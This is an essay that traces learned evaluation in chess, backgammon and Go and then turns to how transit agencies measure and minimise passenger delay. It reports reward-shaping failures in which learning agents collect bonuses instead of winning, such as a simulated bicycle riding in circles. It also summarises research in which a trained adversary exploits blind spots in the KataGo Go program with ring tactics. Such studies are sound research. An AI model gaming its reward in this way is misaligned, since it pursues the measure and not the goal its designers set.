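The first win changes only C, the position next to the result. In the second game B moves halfway towards C's new value, and in the third A rises too. In the fourth game A and B go up although the program lost, because the next position still had a high value when the program left them. The loss lowers C at once, and the next game through these positions will bring B down to 0.66 whatever its result. With α at 0.5 the estimates fluctuate a lot. If the program won three games in four from C and α shrank gradually, all three would settle near 0.75.

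Temporal-difference learning does better than the simpler method of waiting for the end of the game and moving every position's score towards the result when different positions lead to the same later position. Suppose the program has played thousands of games through position C and has accurately scored it at 0.75. It then reaches C from a new position and happens to lose. The simpler method would move the new position's score towards a loss, while the temporal-difference rule moves it towards 0.75, which is much closer to the position's true value.

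The result of the game also serves the same purpose as Samuel's fixed term. A program that scored every position at 0.5 would measure no error in the middle of a game, but its score would be wrong by half a point at the end of every game.

Chess has too many positions to list their scores in a table, so a program adjusts the weights of a formula instead. When the score is a weighted sum, each weight changes by α × delta × x, where delta is the error in the estimate and x is the amount of that feature in the position. If the estimate was 0.25 too low, α is 0.01, and the player had one extra pawn and eight extra moves, the pawn weight rises by 0.0025 and the mobility weight by 0.02. In a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, a similar calculation finds how much each of thousands or millions of weights contributed to the error.

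### Self-play: TD-Gammon and AlphaZero

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, applied this to backgammon in the early 1990s. His TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated the chances of each result. It started with random weights and trained by playing both sides of every game. The first version received only the raw position of the pieces. After about 300,000 games, it played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had used hand-designed features and learned from moves labelled by an expert.

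Tesauro then added such features to TD-Gammon's inputs as well. A later version, trained on 1.5 million games, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. It played some opening rolls differently from the customary way, and many experts came to favor its plays.

Backgammon suits self-play unusually well because the dice force players into positions they wouldn't choose. Chess has no such random element, so two copies of a program with the same evaluation error can avoid the same good moves for a very long time.

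DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) overcame this problem by adding random variation to its choice of moves and playing a very large number of games. For any position, its network produced an estimate v of the final result, between −1 and +1, and a probability for each legal move. A search used both outputs to concentrate on moves that the network rated as likely or that had led to good positions. After each game, training moved v towards the actual result. It also moved the probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, so they were learned from looking ahead, as Samuel's formula had been.

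AlphaZero trained for nine hours on several thousand of Google's specialised chips, and after about four hours it surpassed the version of Stockfish then used as a benchmark. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Critics objected that Stockfish had to play at a fixed minute per move and was not the newest version, and DeepMind later repeated the comparison on fairer terms with a similar outcome. Sadmine, Husna and Müller point out in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* that the Stockfish that lost had no neural network. A hand-written evaluation had lost to a learned one, but the two programs also differed in their search methods and hardware, so the match couldn't show how much of the gap was due to the evaluation.

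### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A program that is rewarded only at the end of the game learns slowly at first. Small rewards during the game for something useful, such as taking a piece, could speed up learning, but Sutton and Barto warn against them. Their warning can be expressed in simple numerical terms.

Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw is worth 0, and each captured pawn earns a bonus of 0.2. White can give checkmate now and earn 1, or take a pawn on each of the next six moves and earn 1.2, after which Black escapes with a draw. An agent that maximises total reward will take the pawns instead of giving checkmate, and more training will only reinforce that choice.

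Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this never changes which policy is best. To see why, add up the bonuses over a whole game that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until it ends at step T, with the usual discounts:

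[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every term after it. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every finished game to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every policy's value from a given situation falls by the same amount,

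v′_π(s) = v_π(s) − Φ(s)

and so the policy that was best before is still best.

In the chess example, let Φ be 0.2 times White's lead in pawns. White still earns 0.2 for each of the six pawns it takes. If the game ends in a draw, the potential drops from 1.2 to zero, which subtracts 1.2 and brings the total to 0. Checkmate still earns 1. If the final potential were not set to zero, White would keep the 1.2 and the original fault would return.

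The same cancellation prevents an agent from gaining reward by going in circles. Ng and his colleagues discuss a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained to ride to a goal, with a bonus for progress towards it and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the bonus on each lap. Without discounting, the bonuses and penalties from a potential add up to zero over a lap that returns to its starting point.

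They also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form will, in some environment, make the agent prefer a policy that was not originally the best one. Such a bonus may still work if the designer knows the environment well, but it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

Shannon's formula, suitably scaled, would make a good Φ. The closer Φ is to the true value function, the more it helps, and if the two were equal, the agent would only need to look one step ahead. A bad Φ can slow learning but can't change what the agent ought to learn. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a common family of learning methods, adding such a bonus has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ. This agrees with Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints about good play into the initial value function.

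The theorem covers the best policy under the modified rewards, but an agent in a large game usually finishes training well before it reaches that policy. Two agents trained for the same time, one with the bonus and one without, may play quite differently, and we can't tell from the proof which will play better.

### Stockfish replaces its formula

Stockfish allows a cleaner comparison of hand-written and learned evaluation than Samuel's program or AlphaZero, which were built around learning. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a network to the existing program as a second way to score positions, alongside the hand-written evaluation, and left the search largely unchanged.

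Stockfish's neural network uses a design that Yu Nasu published in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It runs on an ordinary processor. The first layer adds up a contribution from each piece on its square. When a piece moves, the program saves time by subtracting the old contribution and adding the new one, usually without recalculating the rest. Stockfish still searched only about half as many positions per second with the network as without it.

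The network was still much stronger than the hand-written evaluation. In 60,000 fast games between the two, reported in the Stockfish announcement of August 2020, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63 per cent of the available points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 93 Elo. A further 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads showed nearly the same advantage, 89 Elo. Stockfish 12 was the first release with the network, and according to its release notes, it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped.

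The network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to a moderate depth. The tools that produced this data ran Stockfish's own search, so the first scores the network learned from were almost certainly based on the hand-written evaluation it later replaced. This can work because a mediocre formula plus some search gives a better score than the formula alone, a fact Samuel had also relied on. A network that directly reproduces the searched score gains several moves of look-ahead from a single evaluation, and the search can then look further ahead.

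Later Stockfish networks learned from the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, whose own network had learned from the results of games against itself. The Stockfish developers worked with Leela's team from version 14 on, and their notes for version 18 mention training on more than 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. The knowledge in Stockfish's score therefore comes indirectly from game results.

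Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for three years after adopting a neural network, but used it less and less. *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the change, describes a patch from August 2020 that used the network when material was fairly balanced and the hand-written evaluation when one side was far ahead. The hand-written evaluation was faster, and a rough score is good enough when a player is a rook up. The patch gained about 20 Elo points.

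By the summer of 2023, the old hand-written evaluation added little to Stockfish's strength. The developers removed it, along with the roughly one quarter of the program's code that it occupied, and measured losses of 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo points in three runs of 100,000 games. In the note accompanying the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, they called the old formula "probably the best of its class" but said it had become unimportant for the program's strength.

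Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the program's documentation, puts the old evaluation at about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. At that gap, a version that used only the hand-written formula would score about 20% of the available points against a version that used the network. The loss of 2 Elo points is smaller because it measures only what the formula still added to a program that already had the network and consulted the formula only in lopsided positions. The gap between the formula and the network had grown from about 90 Elo points in August 2020 because the networks kept improving while the formula did not.

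Stockfish's developers had hoped that removing the hand-written evaluation would encourage the development of a fast, less accurate network for positions that were nearly decided. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without that evaluation, included such a network. Version 19 removed the network in September 2026 because it had been misjudging some of the positions it handled.

Stockfish 19, the current release, scores positions with a single network. The developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored. In tests against version 18, it won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. The developers credit part of the gain to removing some redundant input features that described threats and adding others that described pairs of pawns. People still have to choose some of the network's inputs, as Samuel did for his program, but they no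 longer decide how much any input is worth.

### Reading a learned score

In a 2023 forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a user called carldaman objected that the network was a black box that gave "pure strength" but took away style. No single weight in the network corresponds to doubled pawns, so a programmer who dislikes how it treats them has no penalty to change. A programmer who wants it to play more patiently or more aggressively has to change the training data and retrain it.

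This makes a program's choices harder to explain. But a hand-written score as large as Deep Blue's was already hard to read, and researchers can recover parts of what a network has learned.

In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, fitted a simple count of pieces to the results of AlphaZero's games against itself. With a pawn as 1, they got about 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen, close to Shannon's 3, 3, 5 and 9. AlphaZero had not been given any of these numbers, so the match is decent evidence that the traditional values reflect something about chess and not just habit.

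In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used the terms of Stockfish's old evaluation as a list of human concepts to look for in AlphaZero's network. They recorded the network's internal activity and tested whether simple formulas could predict each term from it. The formulas could predict many of the terms, and material became important earlier in training than subtler concepts such as king safety. However, the network may not use a concept to reach its score even if the concept can be predicted from its activity, and the method finds only concepts that somebody has thought to test.

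Scoring functions can be checked more directly on positions whose exact value is known. Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, and the results are in public tables. Sadmine and colleagues used these results to check the moves that Stockfish 15.1 and Leela chose without search in endings with three, four and five pieces. Stockfish's move gave up the win in 1.47 per cent of won positions and the draw in 1.67 per cent of drawn ones. Leela's figures were 1.32 and 1.07 per cent.

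Stockfish had some weaknesses that the averages don't show. With a bishop and a knight against a lone pawn, it turned 7.5 per cent of the draws into losses. With a queen and a rook against a pawn, it rarely made mistakes, but 87 per cent of them came when it was attacking the pawn, which human players would usually just take. Searching only 400 positions removed a large share of the errors in the four sets where Sadmine and colleagues tried it. They had also limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850, which weakens its play, so the figures probably exaggerate the network's faults.

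### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Errors of this sort are scattered, and an opponent could rarely steer a game towards one. But in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that some errors can be found and exploited systematically. They froze KataGo, a Go program of the AlphaZero type that is far stronger than any human, and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat that frozen version.

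The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. It won not by being good at Go but by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo kept scoring the ring as safe until it was too late to save, and then lost all of it at once. The trick also worked on other strong Go programs and was simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

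More search helped KataGo but didn't eliminate the problem. The most likely explanation is that games between two copies of KataGo almost never contained such rings, so training had never corrected the network's scores for them. A human novice can see that such a ring is in danger by counting the empty points beside it.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested whether three defences could close the gap. KataGo's developers had already started adding positions with rings to its training, and a newly trained adversary beat that version 91 per cent of the time. Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A new adversary beat the final version 81 per cent of the time. They also built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the fault lay in how KataGo's network passes information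 between neighbouring points. An adversary beat that program 78 per cent of the time.

Some of the defences stopped the attacks they had been trained on, but each new adversary found another way to win, usually with another version of the same ring. The program had learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general rule.

KataGo's average strength is not a guide to its worst case, because its rating comes from the positions that ordinary opponents produce, and an opponent looking for a weakness will produce different ones. In defence of learned evaluation, the adversary needed a frozen opponent and many practice games against it, which nobody gets in a tournament. Hand-written scores also have blind spots, as the horizon effect showed, and no hand-written Go program came near KataGo's level.

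### The rules and the result

People set the goal for each of these learning programs. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and a result of +1, 0 or −1, and training determined the rest. Tomašev and Kramnik's study showed how much depends on that small hand-written part by retraining AlphaZero under nine altered sets of rules, including one that made stalemate a win for the side that delivers it. The program played differently under each set, and the estimated values of the pieces also changed.

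Even in a board game, the result under the written rules can differ from the result people think is right. Before the ring attack, Wang and his colleagues had found an adversary that beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. The adversary left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. Once both players had passed, the game ended, and the rules used for computer Go counted those stones as alive, so the territory around them belonged to nobody and the adversary won. Many Go players objected that KataGo should have won, because human players would have agreed to remove the dead stones before counting. Evidence from games could not have settled the dispute, because it was about the scoring rule.

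The rules of Go define who wins. For tasks where no rule defines success, developers sometimes train a reward model on people's judgements and use its output in place of a game result. A transit operator more often picks something it can already measure, such as how many minutes late passengers arrive.

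## How transit delay is measured and minimised

A transit agency can count late trains, measure the gaps between trains, or estimate how much time passengers lose. Two of these measures can rank the same pair of lines in opposite orders and lead a dispatcher to opposite decisions about the same train.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Train punctuality, or on-time performance | The share of trains that reach the end of the line no more than a few minutes late |
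| Wait assessment | The share of gaps between trains that are less than 25 per cent longer than scheduled |
| Excess wait time | The average minutes passengers wait at a stop, minus what they would wait if every vehicle ran as scheduled |
| Excess journey time | The average minutes passengers spend waiting and riding, minus the scheduled time for both |
| Average passenger delay | The average minutes by which passengers arrive later than planned |

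### Counting late trains

Measuring train punctuality requires only a timetable, a record of arrivals and a chosen limit on how late a train can be and still count as on time. Countries set different limits. Dutch railways allow three minutes, German ones just under six, and Italian long-distance services 15.

Under the section of the New York Public Authorities Law headed *Metropolitan transportation authority transit performance metrics*, a subway train counts as on time if it reaches its last stop no more than five minutes late, and a commuter train if it is no more than five minutes and 59 seconds late. A subway train that skips a planned stop counts as late regardless of when it arrives. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs both systems, must also publish the share of trains that arrived more than four minutes late but within the limit.

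Most passengers get off before the last stop. A train can lose eight minutes in the middle of its route, make them up on a generously timed final stretch, and count as on time, although everyone who got off in between was late. Conversely, if every train on a 10-minute service runs exactly 10 minutes late all day, punctuality is zero, but trains still come every 10 minutes and rides take the usual time, so a passenger who turns up at random isn't delayed.

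Agencies still have reasons to count trains. *Passenger-Centric Performance Metrics for the New York City Subway* (2019) says such measures typically don't represent what customers experience, but are useful internally because they indicate what staff need to do to improve the service. Accountability is another reason. Britain's rail regulator wanted to compare the regional divisions ("routes") of the company that runs the tracks. In *Route performance measurement* (2017), the regulator's consultants, Steer Davies Gleave, ranked five aims for the measure. Reflecting the customer's experience came fourth, after fair comparison between routes, ease of calculation and consistency with existing measures.

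Steer Davies Gleave considered weighting each train's delay by its number of passengers, but objected that a route's managers have little influence over how many people use each service. They recommended counting the minutes of train delay that the company had caused on each route, adjusted for how busy the tracks were. They also thought lateness arguably reflected passengers' experience better than delay minutes, because the delay records leave out small delays. But the company recorded lateness at points that didn't match the boundaries between routes, so nobody could tell which route had caused it.

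### Gaps between vehicles and time spent waiting

Passengers on a frequent line mostly turn up without checking the timetable. If they arrive at random, their average wait depends on both how many vehicles run and how evenly they are spaced.

Suppose that λ passengers arrive per minute and everyone boards the first vehicle. During a gap of H minutes, λH passengers arrive. The first waits nearly H minutes and the last hardly waits at all, so the average is H/2, and together they wait λH × H/2 = λH²/2 minutes. Over many gaps, the mean wait is the total waiting time divided by the number of passengers:

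mean wait = E[λH²/2] / E[λH] = E[H²] / (2E[H])

Here E[H] is the average gap and E[H²] is the average of the squared gaps. The arrival rate λ cancels out.

If a bus comes exactly every 10 minutes, the mean wait is 100/20, or 5 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, the same number of buses run and the average gap is still 10 minutes. But the average squared gap rises from 100 to (25 + 225)/2 = 125, so the mean wait rises to 125/20, or 6.25 minutes. Three in four passengers arrive during the long gap and wait 7.5 minutes on average, while the rest wait 2.5. Averaging over the gaps instead of the passengers would still give 5 minutes and hide the increase.

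Since E[H²] equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps, the formula also splits into two parts:

mean wait = E[H]/2 + Var(H) / (2E[H])

The first part is the wait for perfectly even service. If the timetable has even gaps and every bus runs, the second part is the excess wait time, here 25/20 or 1.25 minutes. If the buses bunch so badly that they arrive in pairs every 20 minutes, the gaps are 0 and 20 minutes and the mean wait is 10 minutes, the same as with half as many buses evenly spaced.

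Assuming that passengers arrive at random is reasonable for a bus that runs every 10 minutes but wrong for a train that runs every half hour, because most people will look up the time and come for a particular departure. The formula also underestimates the wait when vehicles are too full for everyone to board.

### The argument over wait assessment in New York

For years the MTA's preferred measure of subway delay was wait assessment, which is based on the gaps between trains but doesn't convert them into waiting time. A gap fails if it is at least 25 per cent longer than scheduled, and the score is the share of gaps that pass.

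TransitCenter, an advocacy and research group in New York, said in *To Improve Transit, Be Smart About Delays* (2016) that riders couldn't tell what a good score was, and that the measure ignored how late a train was and how many people the delay affected. On a line with a train every four minutes, a six-minute gap in the Bronx at 6 a.m. counted the same as a 15-minute gap at Grand Central in the rush hour.

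The second complaint holds even if both places are equally busy. Suppose one passenger arrives per minute. Six people arrive during the six-minute gap and wait 3 minutes on average instead of the scheduled 2, so together they lose 6 minutes. Fifteen people arrive during the 15-minute gap and wait 7.5 minutes on average, so together they lose 82.5 minutes, nearly 14 times as much.

Wait assessment can therefore rank two lines in the wrong order. In this invented example, both lines have a scheduled gap of 10 minutes, so a gap fails at 12.5 minutes.

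| Gaps, repeating (minutes) | Wait assessment | Mean wait | Excess wait time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 13 | 50% | 5.45 min | 0.45 min |
| 6, 6, 6, 22 | 75% | 7.40 min | 2.40 min |

The second line scores better, although its passengers lose more than five times as much time. To raise the first line's score, a manager would only need to shorten the 13-minute gaps by just over half a minute.

In WNYC's *The MTA Is Measuring Delays All Wrong, And They Know It* (2017), an MTA spokesperson defended wait assessment as "a better reflection of the customer experience". That seems right compared with train punctuality, since wait assessment checks whether trains come at regular intervals, and riders on a frequent line care more about that than whether each train keeps to its timetable. The problem with wait assessment is its pass mark. WNYC also quoted the MTA's managing director, Ronnie Hakim, as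 telling a City Council hearing that the way the agency reported its statistics didn't really help customers.

TransitCenter's *Memo to MTA Board* (2016) proposed a replacement, excess journey time, which covers delays on the train as well as on the platform. A figure of two minutes for the 6 train means that the average rider on that line loses two minutes per ride. TransitCenter recommended publishing the measure alongside on-time performance, because the operator of a complex system also needs to know whether it is running the service it planned. It argued that the new measure would encourage staff to work on the longest delays affecting the most people, and that the MTA already collected the necessary data.

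In September 2017 the MTA adopted a measure very similar to excess journey time. Streetsblog New York City's *MTA Will Start Using Common-Sense Metrics to Show Subway Riders How Their Trains Perform* (2017) described a new online dashboard with two figures, additional platform time and additional train time. Additional platform time is the average wait beyond what is scheduled, and additional train time is the average extra time on board. Their sum is called additional journey time.

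State law now requires the MTA to publish all three every month, along with customer journey time performance, the share of trips that take no more than five minutes longer than scheduled. The law doesn't require wait assessment, which the MTA still publishes, but only for peak hours and at selected points on each line.

Train punctuality has been harder to replace as a measure. The MTA described 2025 as a record year in which 83.7 per cent of weekday trains were on time, according to Mass Transit's *MTA sees record improvement on customer satisfaction survey* (2026). The MTA's *New York City Transit Key Performance Metrics* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 79.0 per cent of weekday subway trains were on time and 83.0 per cent of customer trips finished within five minutes of schedule. These figures exclude the two main days of a blizzard for every line. Even if included, the worse of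 those days would have had little effect on a measure weighted by passengers, because ridership fell to 22 per cent of its level on other winter Mondays.

### Estimating passenger delay from fare cards

Transit agencies don't time each passenger's journey directly, so they have to reconstruct journeys from their records. They need to know where and when passengers entered the system, where they left, which trains were scheduled and how those trains actually ran.

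Some transit systems, such as Washington's, have passengers tap a card in and out, so the agency knows how long each journey took. WMATA's *Metro Service Excellence Dashboard Performance Measure Definitions* defines a journey as on time if it takes no longer than the train's running time, plus one full scheduled gap between trains, plus a fixed allowance for walking between gate and platform. The full gap is included because a passenger who just misses a train can wait that long even when trains run on schedule. As a result, when trains are scheduled every 12 minutes, a passenger who reaches the platform just as a train is due can be delayed by up to 12 minutes and still count as on time.

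New York subway riders tap or swipe only when they enter, but analysts can usually infer where a rider got off from where the same card is next used. Someone who enters a station in Queens in the morning and one in Manhattan in the evening probably travelled from the first to the second. Analysts then compare the journey the timetable offered with the one that was possible according to records of when the trains actually ran.

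For example, a rider might pass the turnstile at 8:02. The timetable has a train at 8:05 that reaches the rider's stop at 8:25. According to the records, the next train came at 8:09 and reached the stop at 8:31. The rider spent four extra minutes on the platform and two extra minutes on the train, for a delay of six minutes. The agency then averages such delays over all riders.

METRO Magazine contrasted New York's use of actual MetroCard entries with London's journey times, which came from computer models. New York's calculation also relies on assumptions about what riders did after they entered, so the two methods differ less than this contrast suggests. The simplest assumption is that everyone boards the first train, but one L train rider told WNYC that he had just let two crowded trains go by.

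New York's MTA calculates its measures separately for each train a customer uses. If a rider loses four minutes on each of two trains, they arrive eight minutes late, but the MTA counts two trips that both finished within the five-minute limit, with an average delay of four minutes. Average passenger delay, which is defined for a whole journey, would be eight minutes.

### Whether to hold a train for late passengers

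These measures can also serve as objectives. When a train is running late, a dispatcher has to decide whether a connecting train should wait for it. Waiting delays the passengers already on board, but otherwise the passengers changing from the late train miss their connection. Researchers call this the delay management problem.

*Railway Delay Management*, by Gatto, Glaus and colleagues, expresses transit delay as a sum to minimise. Passengers are grouped by route, and w(P) is the number of people in group P. A group adds nothing to the total if it arrives on schedule, δ × w(P) if it arrives δ minutes late, and T × w(P) if it misses a connection, where T is the time until the next train on the same route. In this model, trains can't make up lost time, and changing trains takes no time.

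Suppose a feeder train is 5 minutes late with 20 passengers who want to change, the next connection leaves 30 minutes after this one, and 150 people are already sitting on the connecting train. If the dispatcher holds the train, all 170 people arrive 5 minutes late:

hold: (150 + 20) × 5 = 850 passenger-minutes

leave: 20 × 30 = 600 passenger-minutes

To minimise average delay, the dispatcher should let the train leave, since that gives about 3.5 minutes per person instead of 5. With n connecting passengers and m already on board, holding is better when

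n(T − δ) > mδ

because each connecting passenger saves T − δ minutes and each passenger on board loses δ. Here that means 25n > 750, so the dispatcher should hold the train only for more than 30 connecting passengers, or one for every five people on board.

Other measures lead to other decisions with the same two trains.

| Objective | If the train waits | If it leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
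| Average passenger delay | 5.0 min | 3.5 min | Leave |
| Connecting train punctual, 3-minute limit | Late | On time | Leave |
| Connecting train punctual, 5-minute limit | On time | On time | No difference |
| Passengers no more than 5 minutes late | 170 of 170 | 150 of 170 | Hold |
| Longest delay for any passenger | 5 min | 30 min | Hold |

Train punctuality never gives a reason to hold the connecting train, because a missed connection doesn't make any train late. At best, a loose limit on lateness leaves the dispatcher free to wait. A rule that protects the worst-off passenger has the opposite bias and would hold the train for a single connecting passenger, delaying the 150 people on board by 5 minutes each to save one person 25 minutes. It would do the same with a thousand people on board.

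The calculation is harder when the held train has connections of its own. With 40 connecting passengers instead of 20, holding causes 950 passenger-minutes of delay and leaving causes 1,200, so the train should wait. But if holding makes 15 of the 150 people on board miss a later half-hourly train, each of them loses 30 minutes instead of 5. This raises the delay from holding to 1,325 passenger-minutes, so the train should leave. The decision could change again if the later train also waits, though that would delay its own passengers.

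With 40 such decisions there are about a trillion combinations. Gatto, Glaus and colleagues found a shortcut for cases where only one train is late to begin with and nobody changes trains more than twice. They draw each train as a point and label the lines between points with the passenger-minutes lost if one train runs late and the other doesn't. Other lines are labelled with the passenger-minutes lost by people travelling on a late train. A standard algorithm then divides the diagram in two so that the lines it cuts have the smallest possible total. The trains to hold are those on the same side as the late one.

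Gatto, Jacob and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Delay Management* that delay management becomes NP-complete once some passengers change three times, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. The problem is also NP-complete on a single line of stations if trains can make up lost time. Even an operator who has chosen to minimise total passenger delay may therefore have to accept an approximate answer, much as a chess program does.

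### What dispatching software minimises

Corman (2020), in *Interactions and Equilibrium Between Rescheduling Train Traffic and Routing Passengers in Microscopic Delay Management*, found that most train rescheduling models that represent tracks and signals in detail minimise the delay of trains, not passengers. They ignore passengers or include them only as weights, so that a full train counts for more than an empty one. Part of the reason is that in Europe the company that manages the tracks has to treat competing train operators alike and isn't supposed to pursue their commercial aims.

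Weights help, but passengers react to the dispatcher's decisions. If the dispatcher gives priority to a crowded train, some people on other trains will switch to it or find another route, and the passenger numbers used to make that decision will be out of date. Corman treats this as a game between the dispatcher and the passengers, and shows that it may have no outcome in which neither side wants to change its choice.

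PANDA, a decision tool that researchers built with the German railway Deutsche Bahn, puts passengers first. Every 30 seconds it takes in the latest delays and looks for connections that are at risk. For each one it simulates holding the train and letting it go, and works out when the affected passengers would reach their destinations. Lemnian, Müller-Hannemann and Rückert, in *Sensitivity Analysis and Coupled Decisions in Passenger Flow-Based Train Dispatching*, list the seven criteria it then compares:

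- total passenger delay, which ranks the two options the same way as the average
- the number of passengers less than 6 minutes late, who count as on time
- the numbers at least 6, 30, 60 and 120 minutes late, as four separate criteria
- the number left with no acceptable way to finish the journey

Each criterion gets one vote, and PANDA recommends whichever option wins the majority. The dispatcher sees the figures and makes the decision.

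In the example with 20 connecting passengers, leaving gets one vote because its total delay is lower. Holding the train keeps everyone's delay under six minutes, so it gets the votes for both criteria that use the six-minute limit, and it also gets the vote for the 30-minute criterion. The options tie on the other three criteria. PANDA's rule therefore recommends holding by three votes to one, even though leaving gives a lower average delay. It would recommend the same for a single connecting passenger, because a vote records only which option is better on a criterion, not by how much.

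If the feeder is six minutes late instead of five, holding would put all 170 people over the limit. Both six-minute criteria would then favour leaving, and the recommendation would become three to one for leaving. Those two criteria always give the same result, because every affected passenger is either under six minutes late or not, so the six-minute limit is effectively counted twice. Lemnian and colleagues say that the criteria came from discussions with practitioners, that the thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary", and that an operator can easily change them.

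Lemnian and colleagues were more worried about the passenger counts. PANDA had no live data on who was on each train and relied on Deutsche Bahn's planning estimates, which can't account for unusual groups such as a school class on an outing. They therefore calculated, for several thousand cases, the smallest change in passenger numbers that would reverse the recommendation, and found that a significant fraction of the recommendations were highly sensitive to small changes. They also tested having the program consider several connections together instead of assuming that later trains follow the standard waiting rules. This improved the solution in about 6.3 per cent of cases.

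## What average passenger delay leaves out

Average passenger delay and all seven of PANDA's criteria compare passengers' arrivals with the timetable. They don't help an operator judge whether the timetable itself was good, or notice people who no longer travel because of it.

It helps to ask what the measure is for. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) begins by listing a task's objectives and asking why each one matters, then asks the same about the answers. In its driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, and "avoid tolls" is a way of saving money. A transit operator wants passengers to arrive on time so that they don't miss connections or appointments, which matters because people travel to get somewhere. The goal behind the measure is roughly that people get where they want to go, reliably and at a tolerable cost.

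Passengers also care about things other than delay. *Measuring train performance* (2024), from the British passenger watchdog Transport Focus, reports a survey of 2,000 rail passengers in Britain. Being on time ranked highest, with 81 per cent calling it very or quite important, compared with 78 per cent for a clean train and 76 per cent each for frequent trains and room to sit or stand in comfort.

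### People and minutes that never enter the average

Average passenger delay covers only people who made a journey. Suppose 80 passengers arrive 2 minutes late and 20 on a bad branch line arrive 17 minutes late, for an average of 5 minutes. If those 20 buy cars and stop taking the train, the average drops to 2 minutes, even though the trains are no more punctual. It is hard to establish how often this happens. In a draft report, Germany's Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026) warned that trust in rail was weakening, which makes such losses plausible but doesn't show how many there are.

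The average also excludes lost time that the planner has already built into the timetable. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes on 50% of days, 36 minutes on 30%, and 45 minutes on the other 20%. A train that gets ahead of its timetable waits, so it never arrives early.

| Planned journey | Average delay | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 4.8 min | 34.8 min |
| 36 min | 1.8 min | 37.8 min |
| 45 min | 0 min | 45.0 min |

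The delay disappears while the average journey gets ten minutes longer. Someone who must never be late has to allow 45 minutes under all three timetables, so padding only removes their chance of arriving early. Most people don't need that much certainty every day.

Some slack in a timetable is worth having. Deutsche Bahn's *Pufferzeit, Joker-Gleise und Flex-Abfahrten* (2025) explains that on a line with no more trains than it can handle well, reserves absorb small disruptions before delays build up. *FAQ aus der Marktkonsultation 2025*, from its network subsidiary DB InfraGO, makes a similar case for fixed buffers between trains, because fewer delays then pass from one train to the next. But an operator can't use average delay to decide how much slack to add inside a train's journey, because adding more keeps lowering the average until there is no delay left. Passengers also disagree about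 the right amount. In the British survey, 63 per cent put consistent punctuality ahead of a faster journey, but 45 per cent of younger respondents chose speed, compared with 16 per cent of older ones.

Average delay also leaves out crowding, safety and fares. A passenger who stands on a crowded train for 40 minutes adds no more to the average than one who sits. Ten extra minutes on an empty platform count the same at midnight as at noon, although some passengers told Transport Focus that they worried about antisocial behaviour. Only half of those surveyed thought train companies provided a good service for the money, but a fare rise would not change any delay figure.

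Staff can reduce delay at the expense of safety. *The Delinquencies of Buses* (Commercial Motor, 1943) complained of impatient crews who drove off before everyone had boarded, sometimes with people "only half on the platform".

### Two lines with the same average

Two lines can have the same average delay even if the delay is spread very differently among their passengers. On line A, all 100 passengers arrive 5 minutes late. On line B, 90 are on time and 10 arrive 50 minutes late.

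| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Average passenger delay | 5 min | 5 min |
| Passengers less than 6 minutes late | 100 | 90 |
| Late for an appointment if they allowed 4 spare minutes | 100 | 10 |
| Late for an appointment if they allowed 10 spare minutes | 0 | 10 |

Passengers who leave themselves little time do better on line B, while those who allow ten minutes do better on line A. Long delays like those on line B often come from missed connections. In September 2026, passengers on a late suburban train missed their connection to Zwickau at Altenburg, in eastern Germany, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Fahrgäste aus verspäteter S-Bahn stranden am Bahnhof* (2026).

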